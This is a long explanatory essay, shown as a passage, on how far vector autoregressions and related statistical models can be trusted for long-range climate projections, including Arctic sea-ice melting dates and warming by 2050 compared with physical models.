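Expectations affect people's decisions, so an announced carbon tax may change investment before it takes effect. However, a scenario that fixes the CO2 concentration already includes the result of that change. Aerosols and methane depend partly on human choices, so a VAR that forecasts them must make assumptions about behaviour. The Lucas critique applies most directly to effects on the economy. For example, Indonesian farmers who expect temperatures to stay more variable may switch crops, but they would be unlikely to do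 so after a single unusual year.

Physical relationships can also change. Climate Econometrics' *A tale of two sides* (2021) distinguishes three levels of exogeneity for systems in which the economy and the climate affect each other. Weak exogeneity is enough to estimate one side of the system alone. Strong exogeneity also rules out feedback from the outcome to the driver, so a forecaster can predict the driver first and then the outcome. Super exogeneity requires the relationship to hold when a policy or shock changes the driver. The difference between two scenarios measures the effect of emissions only if super exogeneity holds.

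Pretis (2021), in *Exogeneity in climate econometrics*, expresses super exogeneity in physical terms as a "no-tipping point" condition. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system behaves differently, for example because an ice sheet starts to collapse. Less dramatic changes also violate invariance in a linear model. As sea ice shrinks, less is left to melt and expose dark water, so the albedo feedback can't keep the same strength indefinitely.

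Leeper and Zha's warning about small, persistent changes is relevant to climate scenarios, although the mechanism is different. If x falls by one standard deviation in every period, its total fall after n periods is √n times the standard deviation of an n-period total, so the modesty statistic for x reaches 2 after four periods. Most climate scenarios last for decades and can take CO2 to levels outside the range of the data.

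But a value of 2 has no special meaning for the physical climate. In Leeper and Zha's model, people notice a new regime when policy looks statistically unusual, whereas ice doesn't respond to how unusual emissions are statistically. A physical relationship may hold far beyond the range of ordinary shocks, or it may break down at a threshold well within that range. For a climate scenario, the statistic measures how far the path departs from experience, but it doesn't show whether the coefficients will change.

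Testing invariance with detected breaks is also harder for CO2 than for unemployment. The CO2 concentration rose so smoothly from 1980 to 2018 that the Arctic record contains hardly any abrupt shifts, and without shifts the test can't reject invariance. Volcanic eruptions do change radiative forcing abruptly. If a model included aerosols and greenhouse gases in watts per square metre, researchers could use eruptions to check how temperature responds to forcing, though an eruption's effect lasts only a few years.

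Physics provides better evidence for part of the chain. Laboratory measurements show how CO2 absorbs radiation, which gives us good reason to expect the link from concentration to forcing to hold on a path that nobody has observed. But the response of sea ice to that forcing depends on clouds, ocean currents and the state of the ice, and a VAR forecast of that response relies on the assumption that the relationships of the past few decades will continue.

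## What can a few decades of data say about the far future?

Even if the relationships between CO2, temperature and ice never change, a short record may not be enough to measure them. The Arctic model forecasts 42 years ahead from 39 years of data, and Goulet Coulombe and Göbel themselves ask how far anyone can trust such a forecast. The number of lags, the prior and whether to add a time trend are choices that hardly affect next month's forecast but can change the forecast for 2060.

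### How small errors compound

A VAR forecasts the far future by applying the same equations repeatedly. Putting the recent values of all the variables into a single list turns any VAR with several lags into one with a single lag. For the Arctic model, the list has 96 numbers (eight variables times twelve months). Leaving the constants aside, each month's forecast comes from multiplying this list by the same 96 × 96 table of weights.

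The roots of that table determine what happens after many steps. Each root belongs to a pattern of deviations that is multiplied by the root every month, and therefore by the root to the power h after h months. In the two-variable example, the roots are 1 and 0.8, so a shock to x lasts forever, while a deviation of y from its usual level shrinks by a fifth each period.

Tiny differences between roots matter a great deal after 40 years:

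| Monthly root | Deviation of 1 after 12 months | After 480 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.002 | 1.02 | 2.6 |
| 1.004 | 1.05 | 6.8 |

These roots are barely distinguishable in a record the length of the Arctic one. For a single series with no trend and a true root of 0.998, 468 months of data give a standard error of about 0.003, so every root in the table is within about two standard errors of the true one. (The usual formula, √((1 − root²)/T) for T observations, is only rough this close to 1.) Switching to yearly data doesn't help. The equivalent yearly root is 0.976, and its standard error with 39 yearly values is about 0.035, twelve times the monthly one.

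To see what this means for a melting date, suppose that ice extent fell from 8 to 5 million square kilometres over 39 years. Curves with different roots can pass through both end points:

| Monthly root | Extent halfway through the record | 42 years after the record | Reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 6.2 | 3.8 | Never; it levels off at 3.1 |
| 1 (a straight line) | 6.5 | 1.8 | 65 years after the record |
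| 1.002 | 6.8 | Below zero | 29 years after the record |

Within the record, the curves are never much more than 0.3 million square kilometres from the straight line. The band around the 2021 September forecast suggests that individual September values typically differ from their expected value by about 0.44 million. With that much scatter, the difference between either curve and the straight line would be only about one and a half standard errors over 39 Septembers.

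Goulet Coulombe and Göbel expected a root above 1, which describes past CO2 reasonably well. The excess over the pre-industrial level of 278 ppm grew by 2% a year, from about 61 ppm in 1980 to 130 ppm in 2018, which corresponds to a monthly root of 1.0017. At that rate, CO2 would reach about 575 ppm in 2060, between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, where the model's CO2 forecast also lies. If CO2 instead kept rising by 2.5 ppm a year, it would reach about 513 ppm, close to RCP6.0. The "business as usual" forecast therefore depends on whether CO2 growth is still exponential or is now closer to linear.

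Compounding can also produce acceleration that is absent from the data. In a version of the Arctic model that gives each month its own trend, March ice declined linearly from 1980 to 2018, but Goulet Coulombe and Göbel report that its forecast decline seems to speed up in the second half of the century, while the bands widen.

The long-run effect of a driver is just as sensitive. In the two-variable example, y keeps a share a = 0.8 of its previous value and gains 0.1 of the previous x. If x rises permanently by 1, y eventually rises by 0.1/(1 − a):

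| Share kept, a | Rise in y after 1 period | 5 periods | 20 periods | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

If x stayed constant, 40 periods of data would give an estimate of a with a standard error of about 0.09, so estimates of 0.7 or 0.9 would not be unusual. Overestimating a by 0.1 doubles the estimated long-run effect, while underestimating it by 0.1 cuts the effect by a third.

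### How many slow movements does a record contain?

Measuring a series more often does not lengthen the period it covers. Müller and Watson (2024), in *Low-Frequency Analysis of Economic Time Series*, point out that 71 years of quarterly US data contain 285 observations but fewer than three separate 25-year periods. The sample for studying changes over 25 years is therefore very small.

The two economists turn this into a counting rule. They regress the series on its average and a set of smooth waves,

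√2 cos(jπ(t − ½)/T), for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on

where T is the length of the record. The first wave completes half a cycle over the record, the second a full cycle, and the jth repeats every 2T/j years. A record of T years therefore has about 2T/P waves that take P years or longer to repeat. Each wave's coefficient serves as one observation of the slow movements in the series, whether someone measured it yearly or daily.

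| Record | Waves of 10 years or longer | 20 years or longer | 40 years or longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic, 39 years | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| US quarterly data, 71 years | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Global temperature, 174 years | 34 | 17 | 8 |

The Arctic record has only one wave as long as its 42-year forecast. The global record is much better in this respect, with twelve waves at least as long as its 27-year forecast.

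Long-run estimates based on only a few coefficients are imprecise. *Low-Frequency Econometrics* (Müller and Watson, 2015) uses twelve coefficients to summarize swings longer than about 11 years in 272 quarters of US GDP growth. From these, it estimates the long-run standard deviation, which determines how much averages over long periods vary. The 90% interval runs from 3.6 to 7.2, a ratio of 2 between top and bottom. The same calculation with three coefficients, as for swings above 20 years in the Arctic data, gives a ratio of nearly 5. With the 17 coefficients of the global record, the ratio is 1.8. All these figures assume a series whose shocks fade quickly, so the uncertainty is greater for CO2 or sea ice.

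Some of this uncertainty may be permanent. *Long Run Risk in Stationary Structural Vector Autoregressive Models* (2022) studies series that combine ordinary fluctuations with components so slow that they unfold over the whole sample. In that setting, uncertainty about the long run remains even with infinitely many observations, because however long the sample is, it covers only one stretch of some even slower component's history.

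VARs compensate for the shortage of long-run data by using short-run movements to learn about long-run ones. A VAR uses the same coefficients to forecast next month and the next half-century, so every month of data helps to estimate both. Müller and Watson consider this sensible if short-run and long-run behaviour are closely connected, but warn that it can be seriously misleading if they are not.

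The climate gives some reason to doubt that short-run patterns carry over to the long run. From one year to the next, temperature and CO2 growth rise together because El Niño raises both, but over a century CO2 drives temperature. *The Economic Impact of Low- and High-Frequency Temperature Changes* (2025) applies Müller and Watson's method to US temperatures and finds that slow variation is stronger along the coasts, while fast variation is stronger in the interior. The size of a place's short-run temperature swings is therefore a poor guide to the size of its slow ones.

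Müller and Watson's own solution is to discard the fast movements and use only the slow ones, which gives less precise estimates but requires fewer assumptions. That would leave the Arctic model with an average and three coefficients per variable for swings longer than 20 years. These are far too few to estimate how eight variables interact, so an Arctic VAR has to rely on short-run movements.

### How starting values and priors shape the long run

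A VAR can mistake chance movements for a predictable path. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Priors for the Long Run*, explain the problem with a one-variable model, y(t) = c + ρ y(t−1) + ε(t), where ρ is the root. If no shocks ever occurred, the series would follow

y(t) = μ + ρ^(t−1) (y(1) − μ), with μ = c/(1 − ρ)

The series would start from its first observation and gradually approach the level μ. Standard estimation takes the first observation as given, so it doesn't penalise coefficients that put μ implausibly far from where the series began. The estimated model can then explain a long rise or fall as a gradual return to μ from an unusual starting point.

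The economist Christopher Sims showed this with simulated random walks, in which every movement is unpredictable. Models estimated on these data still attributed much of the slow movement to a predictable path. Giannone and his co-authors prove that, for a random walk without drift or a series close to one, this false predictability persists however large the sample is.

The problem is worse in a VAR, because its predictable path can combine one exponential curve for each lag of each variable. The three economists give a US example with seven variables and five lags, estimated on data from 1955 to 1994. According to the model, someone who knew the coefficients in 1955 could have foreseen most of the rise and fall in interest rates over the following decades and the extremely low rates around 2010. That model combines 35 curves, while the Arctic model combines 96.

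The Minnesota prior, which the Arctic model uses, does not solve the problem. In the US example, the predictable paths are similar with and without the prior at its conventional settings.

Goulet Coulombe and Göbel consider it a strength that their VAR can reproduce the observed decline in sea ice from its own equations. But Giannone and colleagues point out that a flexible VAR tends to reproduce slow movements whether or not anyone could have predicted them. The close match up to 2018 is therefore little evidence that the path to 2060 is right, though this concern is weaker for sea ice than for interest rates, because rising CO2 is a known physical cause of a steady decline.

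When the data are nearly silent about the long run, the prior has more influence. Müller and Watson study how quickly the exchange rate between the dollar and the pound, adjusted for prices, returns to normal after a shock. They have 226 years of data, nearly six times the length of the Arctic record, and try two priors that both look neutral:

| All values equally likely beforehand | Median half-life of a shock | 90% range | Share of a shock left after 40 years, at the median |
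|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly root between 0.5 and 0.999 | 11.7 years | 4.4 to 50.7 | 9% |
| Half-life between 1 and 100 years | 36.8 years | 9.7 to 93.0 | 47% |

One prior is uniform over a range of roots and the other over a range of half-lives, and they give very different forecasts 40 years ahead.

The Arctic model's prior is centred on 0.9, which taken literally means that 72% of any deviation disappears within a year, so the persistence in the forecasts has to come from the data. The exact centre seems to matter little for the melting date, which was originally 2060. When Goulet Coulombe and Göbel used a centre of 1 for data with a slowly changing seasonal pattern, the forecast date was 2061. With 18 variables and a centre of 0.8, it was 2062. However, all three versions extrapolate much the same few decades of decline.

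### What happens with too few lags?

A VAR with too few lags can forecast well for a few periods and badly after that. Suppose that a series really follows y(t) = 0.5 y(t−1) + 0.4 y(t−2) + error, and that a forecaster fits a model with only one lag. With plenty of data, the estimated weight will be 0.83. The effects of a shock of 1 are then:

| Periods after the shock | True effect | Effect in the one-lag model |
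|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The one-lag model fits a single decay rate to a response that has fast and slow parts, so it overstates the effect at first and makes it die out too soon. A lasting push of 1 per period would eventually raise the true series by 10, but the model gives 6.

Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer note that long lags can reduce this kind of bias at distant horizons. They add that the bias matters for conditional forecasts, which combine the same estimated responses to shocks.

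Statistical criteria for choosing the number of lags can favour fewer lags. Goulet Coulombe and Göbel used the deviance information criterion (DIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises complexity; lower scores are better. The DIC was −6,988 for three lags and −6,894 for twelve, but they kept twelve to allow richer responses. Twelve is the safer choice for a forecast to 2060 because the DIC mainly measures how well the model predicts the next month.

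Even with twelve lags, the Arctic model has limited flexibility because its prior constrains later lags more tightly. In the usual form of the Minnesota prior, the model's settings make the prior about 42 times as tight on a variable's weight at lag 12 as on its weight at lag 1. Twelve months is also a short window for the oceans, where some processes take decades. Such a process can affect the forecast only if at least one of the eight variables carries its influence from year to year.

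The number of lags can even change which variable appears to drive the other. Goulet Coulombe and Göbel (2021), in *On Spurious Causality, CO2, and Global Temperature*, fit two-variable VARs to yearly data from 1850 to 2005, each pairing global temperature with one possible influence on it. They calculate how much of the error in forecasting each variable 15 years ahead comes from shocks to the other. They do this twice, because the answer depends on which variable is allowed to affect the other within the same year.

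With four lags, total radiative forcing has a larger influence on temperature than temperature has on forcing under both assumptions. Forcing shocks explain 28% of the error in temperature under one assumption and 47% under the other, while temperature shocks explain 25% and 13% of the error in forcing. With one lag, temperature has the slightly larger influence under one of the two assumptions, 29% against 28%.

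### Series that share a trend

Suppose two unrelated series each rise by 1 unit a year for 39 years, with yearly noise of standard deviation 3. Their correlation is about 0.93. A VAR is less likely than a simple correlation to show a spurious link, because each variable's own past explains much of its trend. But that can leave little evidence about how the two trends are linked.

The two-variable temperature study shows how thin the evidence is, because its result depended on how CO2 was measured. When Goulet Coulombe and Göbel measured CO2 by its radiative forcing, temperature appeared to influence CO2 more than CO2 influenced temperature, with four lags and under either assumption about same-year effects. When they used annual CO2 emissions instead, the direction reversed. They don't conclude that temperature drives CO2, and they say they prefer the conventional direction because of prior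 knowledge, not their two series. The word "spurious" in the study's title refers to a different mistake, ignoring the correlation between forecast errors.

They also estimated the transient climate response, the warming reached when CO2 has doubled after rising by 1% a year for about 70 years. To do this, they added up the effects of a CO2 shock on temperature and on forcing over the horizon, divided the temperature sum by the forcing sum, and multiplied the result by 3.7, because doubling CO2 adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing.

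| Which variable can affect the other in the same year | 20 years, no time trend | 20 years, with trend | 70 years, no time trend | 70 years, with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 affects temperature | 1.99°C | 2.17°C | 2.06°C | 2.58°C |
| Temperature affects CO2 | 0.57°C | 0.85°C | 1.82°C | 2.39°C |

The assumption about same-year effects matters most at 20 years. At 70 years it changes the estimate by only about 0.2°C, while adding a linear time trend to the equations raises it by more than 0.5°C. The data provide little basis for deciding whether to include that trend.

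For the Arctic, Goulet Coulombe and Göbel considered whether CO2 is so smooth that it merely stands in for a missing time trend. Adding a trend worsened the DIC, which rose from −6,894 to −6,817, so they concluded that the model doesn't need one.

This test cannot show whether CO2 causes the decline or is only a proxy for time. If it were only a proxy, adding a time trend would contribute nothing new, and the score would still get worse. Both explanations fit the past equally well, but they have different implications for emissions scenarios. The VAR forecasts slower melting under RCP2.6 because CO2 rises more slowly in that scenario, and this forecast would be wrong if CO2 were only a proxy. The reason to believe that CO2 causes the decline is the physics of greenhouse gases, which the VAR doesn't contain.

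Phella and colleagues warn that trending data can produce spurious results, but their claim that this is not an issue in their Bayesian framework is too strong. Bayesian methods give valid probabilities for trending series if the model and the prior are right, but they don't show whether two trends are really connected. The false predictability described by Giannone and his co-authors also persists under a standard Bayesian prior.

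### What adds real information about the long run?

Shared trends are also useful evidence when the connection is real. Economists call two trending series cointegrated if some combination of them keeps returning to a stable level. In the two-variable example, x wanders without limit, but y − 0.5x always returns to its average, so comparing how far the two moved together directly gives the long-run effect of x on y.

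This makes the long-run effect more certain than the separate coefficients suggest. If x rose by 40 over the record and y eventually rose by half a unit for each unit of x, the estimated weights have to fit that ratio. An estimate of 0.9 for the share that y keeps would come with a weight on x near 0.05, and an estimate of 0.7 would come with one near 0.15. Both pairs imply a long-run effect of 0.5. The earlier range from 0.33 to 1.0 was calculated with the weight on x fixed at 0.1, so it overstates the uncertainty for cointegrated series. Doubling the record also roughly halves the error in the ratio, while most estimates need four times as much data for the same gain.

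A strong long-run link can show up even in a small sample. Müller and Watson compare US GDP growth with growth in productivity over 71 years, using only the averages and the 14 waves of roughly ten years or longer. The correlation between the slow movements is about 0.8, with a 90% range from 0.60 to 0.93, which leaves little doubt that the link exists. Its size is quite uncertain. An extra percentage point of productivity growth goes with 1.1 points of GDP growth, but the range for that figure is 0.71 to 1.49.

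Longer records also help, both by adding waves and by providing more varied evidence than the steady trends since 1980. The years since 1850 include large volcanic eruptions and decades when temperature rose, paused and rose again.

The third source of information is the prior itself, if it comes from good theory. Giannone and colleagues propose a prior for the long run that works in three steps:

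1. Use theory to choose combinations of variables that should wander and combinations that should return to a stable level. In economics, GDP and consumption should grow together, so their common level wanders and their ratio is stable.
2. Pull the model strongly away from using the starting level of a wandering combination to explain what happens later.
3. Pull more gently on the stable combinations, since a ratio that starts far from normal really should drift back.

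The theory only sets how strongly the prior pulls, so the data can outweigh it. In tests on US data with three and seven variables, VARs with this prior forecast data not used for estimation better than more traditional Bayesian VARs did, especially at long horizons. Neither climate VAR uses such a prior, but physics could supply the combinations of variables, for example temperature minus a multiple of radiative forcing.

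### Can the model forecast what happens when CO2 falls?

Even a precise estimate of the long-run link would come from decades in which CO2 rose. The RCP2.6 forecast, in which the ice recovers, applies that link in reverse. Goulet Coulombe and Göbel point out that their data contain about as many downward CO2 shocks as upward ones, so the model was estimated partly on cases where CO2 was below its expected path. But those shocks were small deviations from a rising trend, whereas CO2 in 2060 under RCP2.6 is at least 70 ppm below the model's forecast.

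Each shock's effect on the ice is also tiny. A typical unexpected rise in CO2 eventually lowers ice extent by about 5,000 square kilometres, or 0.1%, and the effect is indistinguishable from zero for the first 15 months. The recovery is the sum of many such effects with the sign reversed.

Slow ocean warming is one reason why the reversal may not work. Suppose that y responds to x in two ways. A fast part closes a fifth of its remaining gap each period and would eventually add 0.35 for each unit of x. A slow part, like heat entering the deep ocean, closes 1% of its gap each period and would eventually add 0.15. Now let x rise steadily from 0 to 40 over 40 periods and then fall back to 0 over the next 40:

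| | Fast part | Slow part | Total y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 40, x at its peak of 40 | 12.3 | 1.0 | 13.3 |
| Period 80, x back at 0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The slow part keeps growing until x has fallen to about 12. It is only 8% of the total while x is rising, so a forecaster with 40 periods of data could easily miss it. By the time x is back at zero, however, it is nearly half of what remains.

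The Arctic model includes sea surface temperature but not the heat stored below. Goulet Coulombe and Göbel decided against adding the upper ocean because unusual temperatures there tend to coincide with unusual temperatures at the surface. That is a fair argument for the upper layers, but it doesn't cover heat that sinks deeper over decades and could slow the cooling once CO2 declines.

CO2 levels also limit how much recovery to expect. Under RCP2.6, CO2 peaks at about 443 ppm around 2050 and falls to about 421 ppm by 2100, still above the 408 ppm of 2018. If the ice responds to the CO2 level with a delay, it could later regain some of what it loses by mid-century. It should not grow back beyond its 2018 extent, because CO2 would be higher than in 2018 and the ice of 2018 had not yet fully responded to the CO2 already in the air.

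Goulet Coulombe and Göbel write that the ice would "even recover earlier losses" by the end of the century. If those include losses from before 2018, the level of CO2 cannot explain the recovery. It might come from the slowdown in CO2 growth, with roots near or above 1 enlarging the model's response over 80 years. The larger model's result, in which the ice stabilises but does not recover, is more consistent with the CO2 levels.

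A linear model also can't represent thresholds, because it responds to CO2 in the same way whatever state the ice and the ocean are in. Some regrowth is physically plausible, because open water in the Arctic freezes again every winter and the ice can thicken once the air and sea cool. But data from 1980 to 2018 aren't enough to determine how quickly this would happen.

A reversal in emissions can have unexpected side effects. Goulet Coulombe and Göbel cite research by Forster and colleagues which found that the fall in emissions during the 2020 pandemic slightly warmed the planet in the short run, because less sulphur pollution meant fewer cooling aerosols. A VAR estimated while CO2 was rising is more reliable when CO2 rises more slowly than when it falls, because CO2 growth varied from year to year in the past.

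## How do the projections compare with physical models and with what has happened since?

On its high path, the global temperature model forecasts warming by 2050 slightly above the IPCC's range for the highest emissions scenario. The Arctic model projects the loss of September ice at about the same time as many physical models, while simpler statistical models project it as early as the 2030s. Observations since 2018 don't yet show which temperature or ice projections are right, but they are evidence against the most extreme ice forecast. Statistical models that include a little physics help explain why the projections differ.

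### When is a physical model also a VAR?

An energy balance model is one of the simplest physical models of global warming. A common version has two layers, one for the air and upper ocean and one for the deep ocean. In yearly steps, their temperatures change as follows:

change in T_m = [F − λ T_m − γ (T_m − T_d)] / H_m

change in T_d = γ (T_m − T_d) / H_d

Here F is radiative forcing, and T_m and T_d are the warming of the upper and deep layers since pre-industrial times. H_m and H_d are the layers' heat capacities. For each degree of surface warming, the planet sends an extra λ watts per square metre to space, and γ measures how easily heat passes between the layers.

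Each year's temperatures depend only on the previous year's values, so this is a VAR with one lag. It is also cointegrated because, although forcing can wander without limit, the surface keeps moving towards the temperature at which λT_m equals F, and the deep ocean towards the surface temperature. Pretis (2020), in *Econometric modelling of climate systems*, shows that energy balance models are equivalent to a cointegrated system that researchers can estimate from yearly data. The working-paper version, *Econometric models of climate systems*, presents this as an answer to critics who saw no physical justification for using cointegration in climate research.

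An ordinary VAR would estimate six weights for the two temperature equations, with weights on F, T_m and T_d in each. The energy balance model has only four coefficients, so it restricts the weights in two ways. Forcing can't warm the deep ocean directly, so its weight in the deep-ocean equation is zero, and the weights on the two temperatures in that equation must add up to 1. The Minnesota prior, by contrast, pulls weights towards zero regardless of what the variables are.

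### From emissions to temperature

Bennedsen, Hillebrand and Koopman put an energy balance model at the end of their chain from emissions to temperature. To see how the chain works, suppose that the air holds 890 billion tonnes of carbon (about 418 ppm of CO2), the surface is 1.3°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, and people emit 11 billion tonnes of carbon in a year. With their rounded estimates, the model takes four steps:

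1. Land and oceans absorb about 6 billion tonnes.
2. The other 5 billion tonnes stay in the air and raise the concentration by about 2.4 ppm.
3. Forcing rises by 5.58 × ln(895/890), or about 0.03 watts per square metre.
4. The extra forcing warms the surface by about 0.003°C in the first year, and by 0.02°C in the long run if it persists.

The model takes the paths of other greenhouse gases, aerosols and natural forcing as given. Unlike the two climate VARs, it starts from emissions, so it can also forecast what happens if emissions stop. In this example, land and oceans would still absorb about 6 billion tonnes in the first year, so the concentration would fall by nearly 3 ppm.

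The three economists tested the form of the forcing equation. The logarithm of the CO2 concentration gave the best balance of fit and simplicity, and the data clearly rejected a square root on its own.

The estimated energy balance model has yearly roots of about 0.69 and 0.997. If CO2 suddenly doubled, adding 3.93 watts per square metre of forcing, the surface would warm quickly at first and then very slowly:

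| Years after CO2 doubles | Surface warming (°C) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.7 |
| Long run | 2.8 |

The slow part takes about 260 years to close half of its gap, so it would be hard to detect in 64 years of surface temperatures. The structure of the physical model makes it possible to use ocean data as well. In the model, ocean heat content equals H_d times deep-ocean temperature, and researchers measure both, so Bennedsen and colleagues can estimate H_d very precisely (265.9, with a standard error of 0.41).

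The long-run effect of CO2 is still uncertain because it depends on λ. The estimate of 2.78°C for a doubling has a standard error of 1.03, which gives a 90% range of roughly 1.1 to 4.5°C. A simulation in the paper suggests that the method also overestimates λ. The three economists generated 1,000 artificial records of 64 years from a model with a λ of 1.44 and estimated λ from each one. The average estimate was 2.21, which would imply long-run warming of 1.8°C instead of 2.7°C. They mention some bias in the heat capacities but not this larger bias in λ.

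The model also assumes that past responses will continue. Each degree of warming is estimated to weaken carbon uptake by about 9%, a smaller effect than in large climate models. Bennedsen and colleagues think this is because the feedback was still weak from 1959 to 2022. If it strengthens, their model will forecast too little CO2 for a given emissions path.

They projected temperature to 2100 under SSP1-1.9, in which emissions fall very rapidly. Measured temperature had a 90% probability of exceeding 1.5°C above the 1850–1900 average in at least one year, but the underlying trend had only a 7% probability of exceeding it when they allowed for uncertainty about the coefficients alone. The gap comes mostly from El Niño and other temporary influences. In the Met Office data they used, 2024 exceeded 1.5°C, so the more likely event has already happened, but it is weak evidence about whether the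 trend will pass the threshold.

### Do physical restrictions improve forecasts?

*Forecasting Climate Change Using a Multivariate Cointegrated System* (Castle, Doornik and colleagues, 2026) extends Pretis's model to Arctic sea ice and sea level. It uses annual data from 1880 to 2023 for six variables: greenhouse gas forcing, aerosol forcing, air temperature, ocean heat content, ice extent and sea level. Four long-run relations connect these variables, and El Niño and natural forcing are external inputs.

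To test the model, they estimated its coefficients on data up to 1993 and forecast the next 30 years. These are the typical (root mean squared) errors:

| Model | Temperature (°C) | Annual ice extent (million km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Cointegrated, with breaks in trend | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Cointegrated, without breaks | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| VAR in levels, with breaks | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| VAR in levels, without breaks | 0.17 | 0.97 |
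| VAR in changes, with breaks | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| VAR in changes, without breaks | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| No change from the last value | 0.49 | 1.10 |

For temperature, the long-run relations cut the error to about half that of the best ordinary VAR. This is the most direct evidence that such relations improve forecasts over decades. But the test was easier than real forecasting, because Castle and colleagues supplied the actual El Niño and natural forcing values and had chosen the model's form using data up to 2023, which a forecaster in 1993 could not have done.

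The physics also restricts the model less than it seems to. The four researchers used it to choose which variables each long-run relation connects, but estimated the signs and sizes of the coefficients from the data. In the version used for forecasting, the long-run ice relation links more ocean heat with more sea ice, the opposite of what they set out to model. That version also includes time trends with breaks in 1963 and 1992, which absorb part of the warming. Its temperature relation alone implies about 1.2°C of warming for doubled CO2. The 2.6°C estimate they report comes from a version without the trends.

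Breaks are also the largest source of uncertainty. Castle and colleagues calculated bands that allow for new breaks as large and frequent as those in the past. These are far wider than bands that cover only ordinary shocks and uncertain coefficients, which is the kind the two climate VARs use.

### Is 3°C by 2050 within the physical range?

Forecasts of warming are comparable only if they use the same baseline. Castle and colleagues convert their forecasts to warming above the 1850–1900 average and compare them with the IPCC's 90% ranges. Phella and colleagues don't state the baseline for their global temperature model's forecasts, but it is probably similar.

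| Scenario | IPCC range for 2050 (°C) | Castle and colleagues (°C) | Phella and colleagues (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-2.6 | 1.39–2.16 | 2.12 | Low path: close to 1.5 |
| SSP2-4.5 | 1.61–2.40 | 2.39 | |
| SSP3-7.0 | 1.74–2.56 | 2.60 | |
| SSP5-8.5 | 1.90–2.87 | 2.68 | High path: almost 3 |

The low-path forecast is well within the IPCC range. The high-path forecast is at or just above the top of the range for SSP5-8.5, even though it assumes lower greenhouse gas concentrations than that scenario. It is about 0.4 to 0.6°C too warm compared with SSP3-7.0 or SSP2-4.5, which are closer in CO2. If the temperature series were relative to 1961–1990, converting it would add 0.37°C and widen the gap.

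The cointegrated model's forecasts are also warm, and by 2100 they are above the IPCC range in three of the four scenarios. Castle and colleagues suggest that this is because their data include the warm years from 2015 to 2023, while the IPCC projections start in 2015. That could explain a constant gap, but under SSP1-2.6 their forecast rises by another 0.38°C between 2050 and 2100, while the middle of the IPCC range hardly changes. The model's time trends may contribute to that rise.

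Ice is harder to compare. All of the model's September ice forecasts are within the IPCC ranges, but the 2050 range for SSP5-8.5 is 0.03 to 4.82 million square kilometres, so almost any forecast would fit. Under SSP1-2.6, the ice grows from 3.72 million square kilometres in 2050 to 4.48 million in 2100 while the air keeps warming. Like the recovery in the Arctic VAR, this growth probably reflects an equation that ties ice directly to greenhouse gases, and it is not independent evidence that the ice would return.

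### Why do the ice dates differ by 20 years?

*When will Arctic sea ice disappear?* (Diebold, Rudebusch and colleagues, 2023) projects a nearly ice-free September in the 2030s. Goulet Coulombe and Göbel, who built the Arctic VAR, are among the co-authors, so they have published central dates about two decades apart.

The 2023 model is a regression without lags:

September ice = a + b × CO2 concentration + error

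The five researchers estimate the model for ice area paired with extent, thickness or volume, and require both measures to reach zero at the same CO2 concentration. They leave out lags because ice in one September barely predicts ice in the next once the trend is removed (the correlation is 0.06). A four-variable VAR with three lags would also need more than 50 coefficients for about 40 yearly observations. Their main results use the CO2 concentration, and they use cumulative emissions since 1850 as a check.

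The following dates are for ice below 1 million square kilometres:

| Model | CO2 path | Central date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on concentration, area and thickness | SSP3-7.0 | 2031 | 2026–2034 |
| Regression on cumulative emissions, area and thickness | SSP3-7.0 | 2033 | 2028–2038 |
| Quadratic time trend, extent | None | 2039 | |
| Arctic VAR, extent | Its own forecast | 2054 | 2047–2065 |
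| CMIP5 average, extent | RCP8.5 | 2068 | |

Diebold and colleagues put the typical date in CMIP6 around mid-century, so the Arctic VAR is closer to the physical models than to the other statistical models.

Some of the gap comes from definitions. Area counts only the part of each grid cell that ice covers, so it is smaller than extent and falls below 1 million km² earlier. The regression dates are also for the first September below the threshold, which random variation can bring forward, while the VAR date is when the median path crosses it.

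The shape of the trend matters more. *Probability Assessments of an Ice-Free Arctic*, the source of the quadratic trend, gives almost a 60% chance of a nearly ice-free Arctic in the 2030s. September extent reaches zero around 2044 or 2045 with the quadratic trend, but only after 2072 with a straight line fitted to the same satellite data. Standard statistical criteria favour the quadratic, but they mainly measure how well it fits past data. *Probability Assessments of an Ice-Free Arctic* also finds that September ice has declined twice as fast as March ice, so the Arctic VAR's single rate of decline for all months may make its projected ice-free date too late, though probably not by much.

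Projections made under different scenarios can be compared by the CO2 concentration at which the ice disappears. In the Arctic VAR, extent reaches zero in 2054 under RCP8.5 and in 2075 under RCP6.0. On the published RCP paths, CO2 is at about 565 ppm and 570 ppm in those years. The regression for extent alone reaches zero at 514 ppm. The difference of 50 to 55 ppm equals more than 20 years of CO2 growth at the recent rate. The VAR's two concentrations are nearly equal, although the ocean would have had 21 more years to warm under RCP6.0. This suggests that the VAR captures little of the slow ocean warming in the energy balance model.

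The sooner the threshold is reached, the less the choice of emissions path can change the date. In the regression with area and thickness, following SSP2-4.5 instead of SSP3-7.0 delays the first nearly ice-free September by only three years, because the two paths have barely diverged by then. In the Arctic VAR, the choice between RCP8.5 and RCP6.0 changes the date by 21 years.

Physical models tend to lose less ice per degree of warming than observations show. Chilcott, Meinshausen and Notz, in *SASIEv.1*, corrected for this with a simple model that converts global temperature into Arctic temperature and then into ice area. They first fitted it to CMIP6 output and then adjusted it to match observations. They express the result as the amount of CO2 that people can still emit from 2023 without a seasonally ice-free Arctic. Diebold and colleagues give a similar budget from 2021, which the table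 reduces by two years of emissions:

| Estimate, based on ice area | Remaining CO2 from 2023 (billion tonnes) | Years at 40 billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
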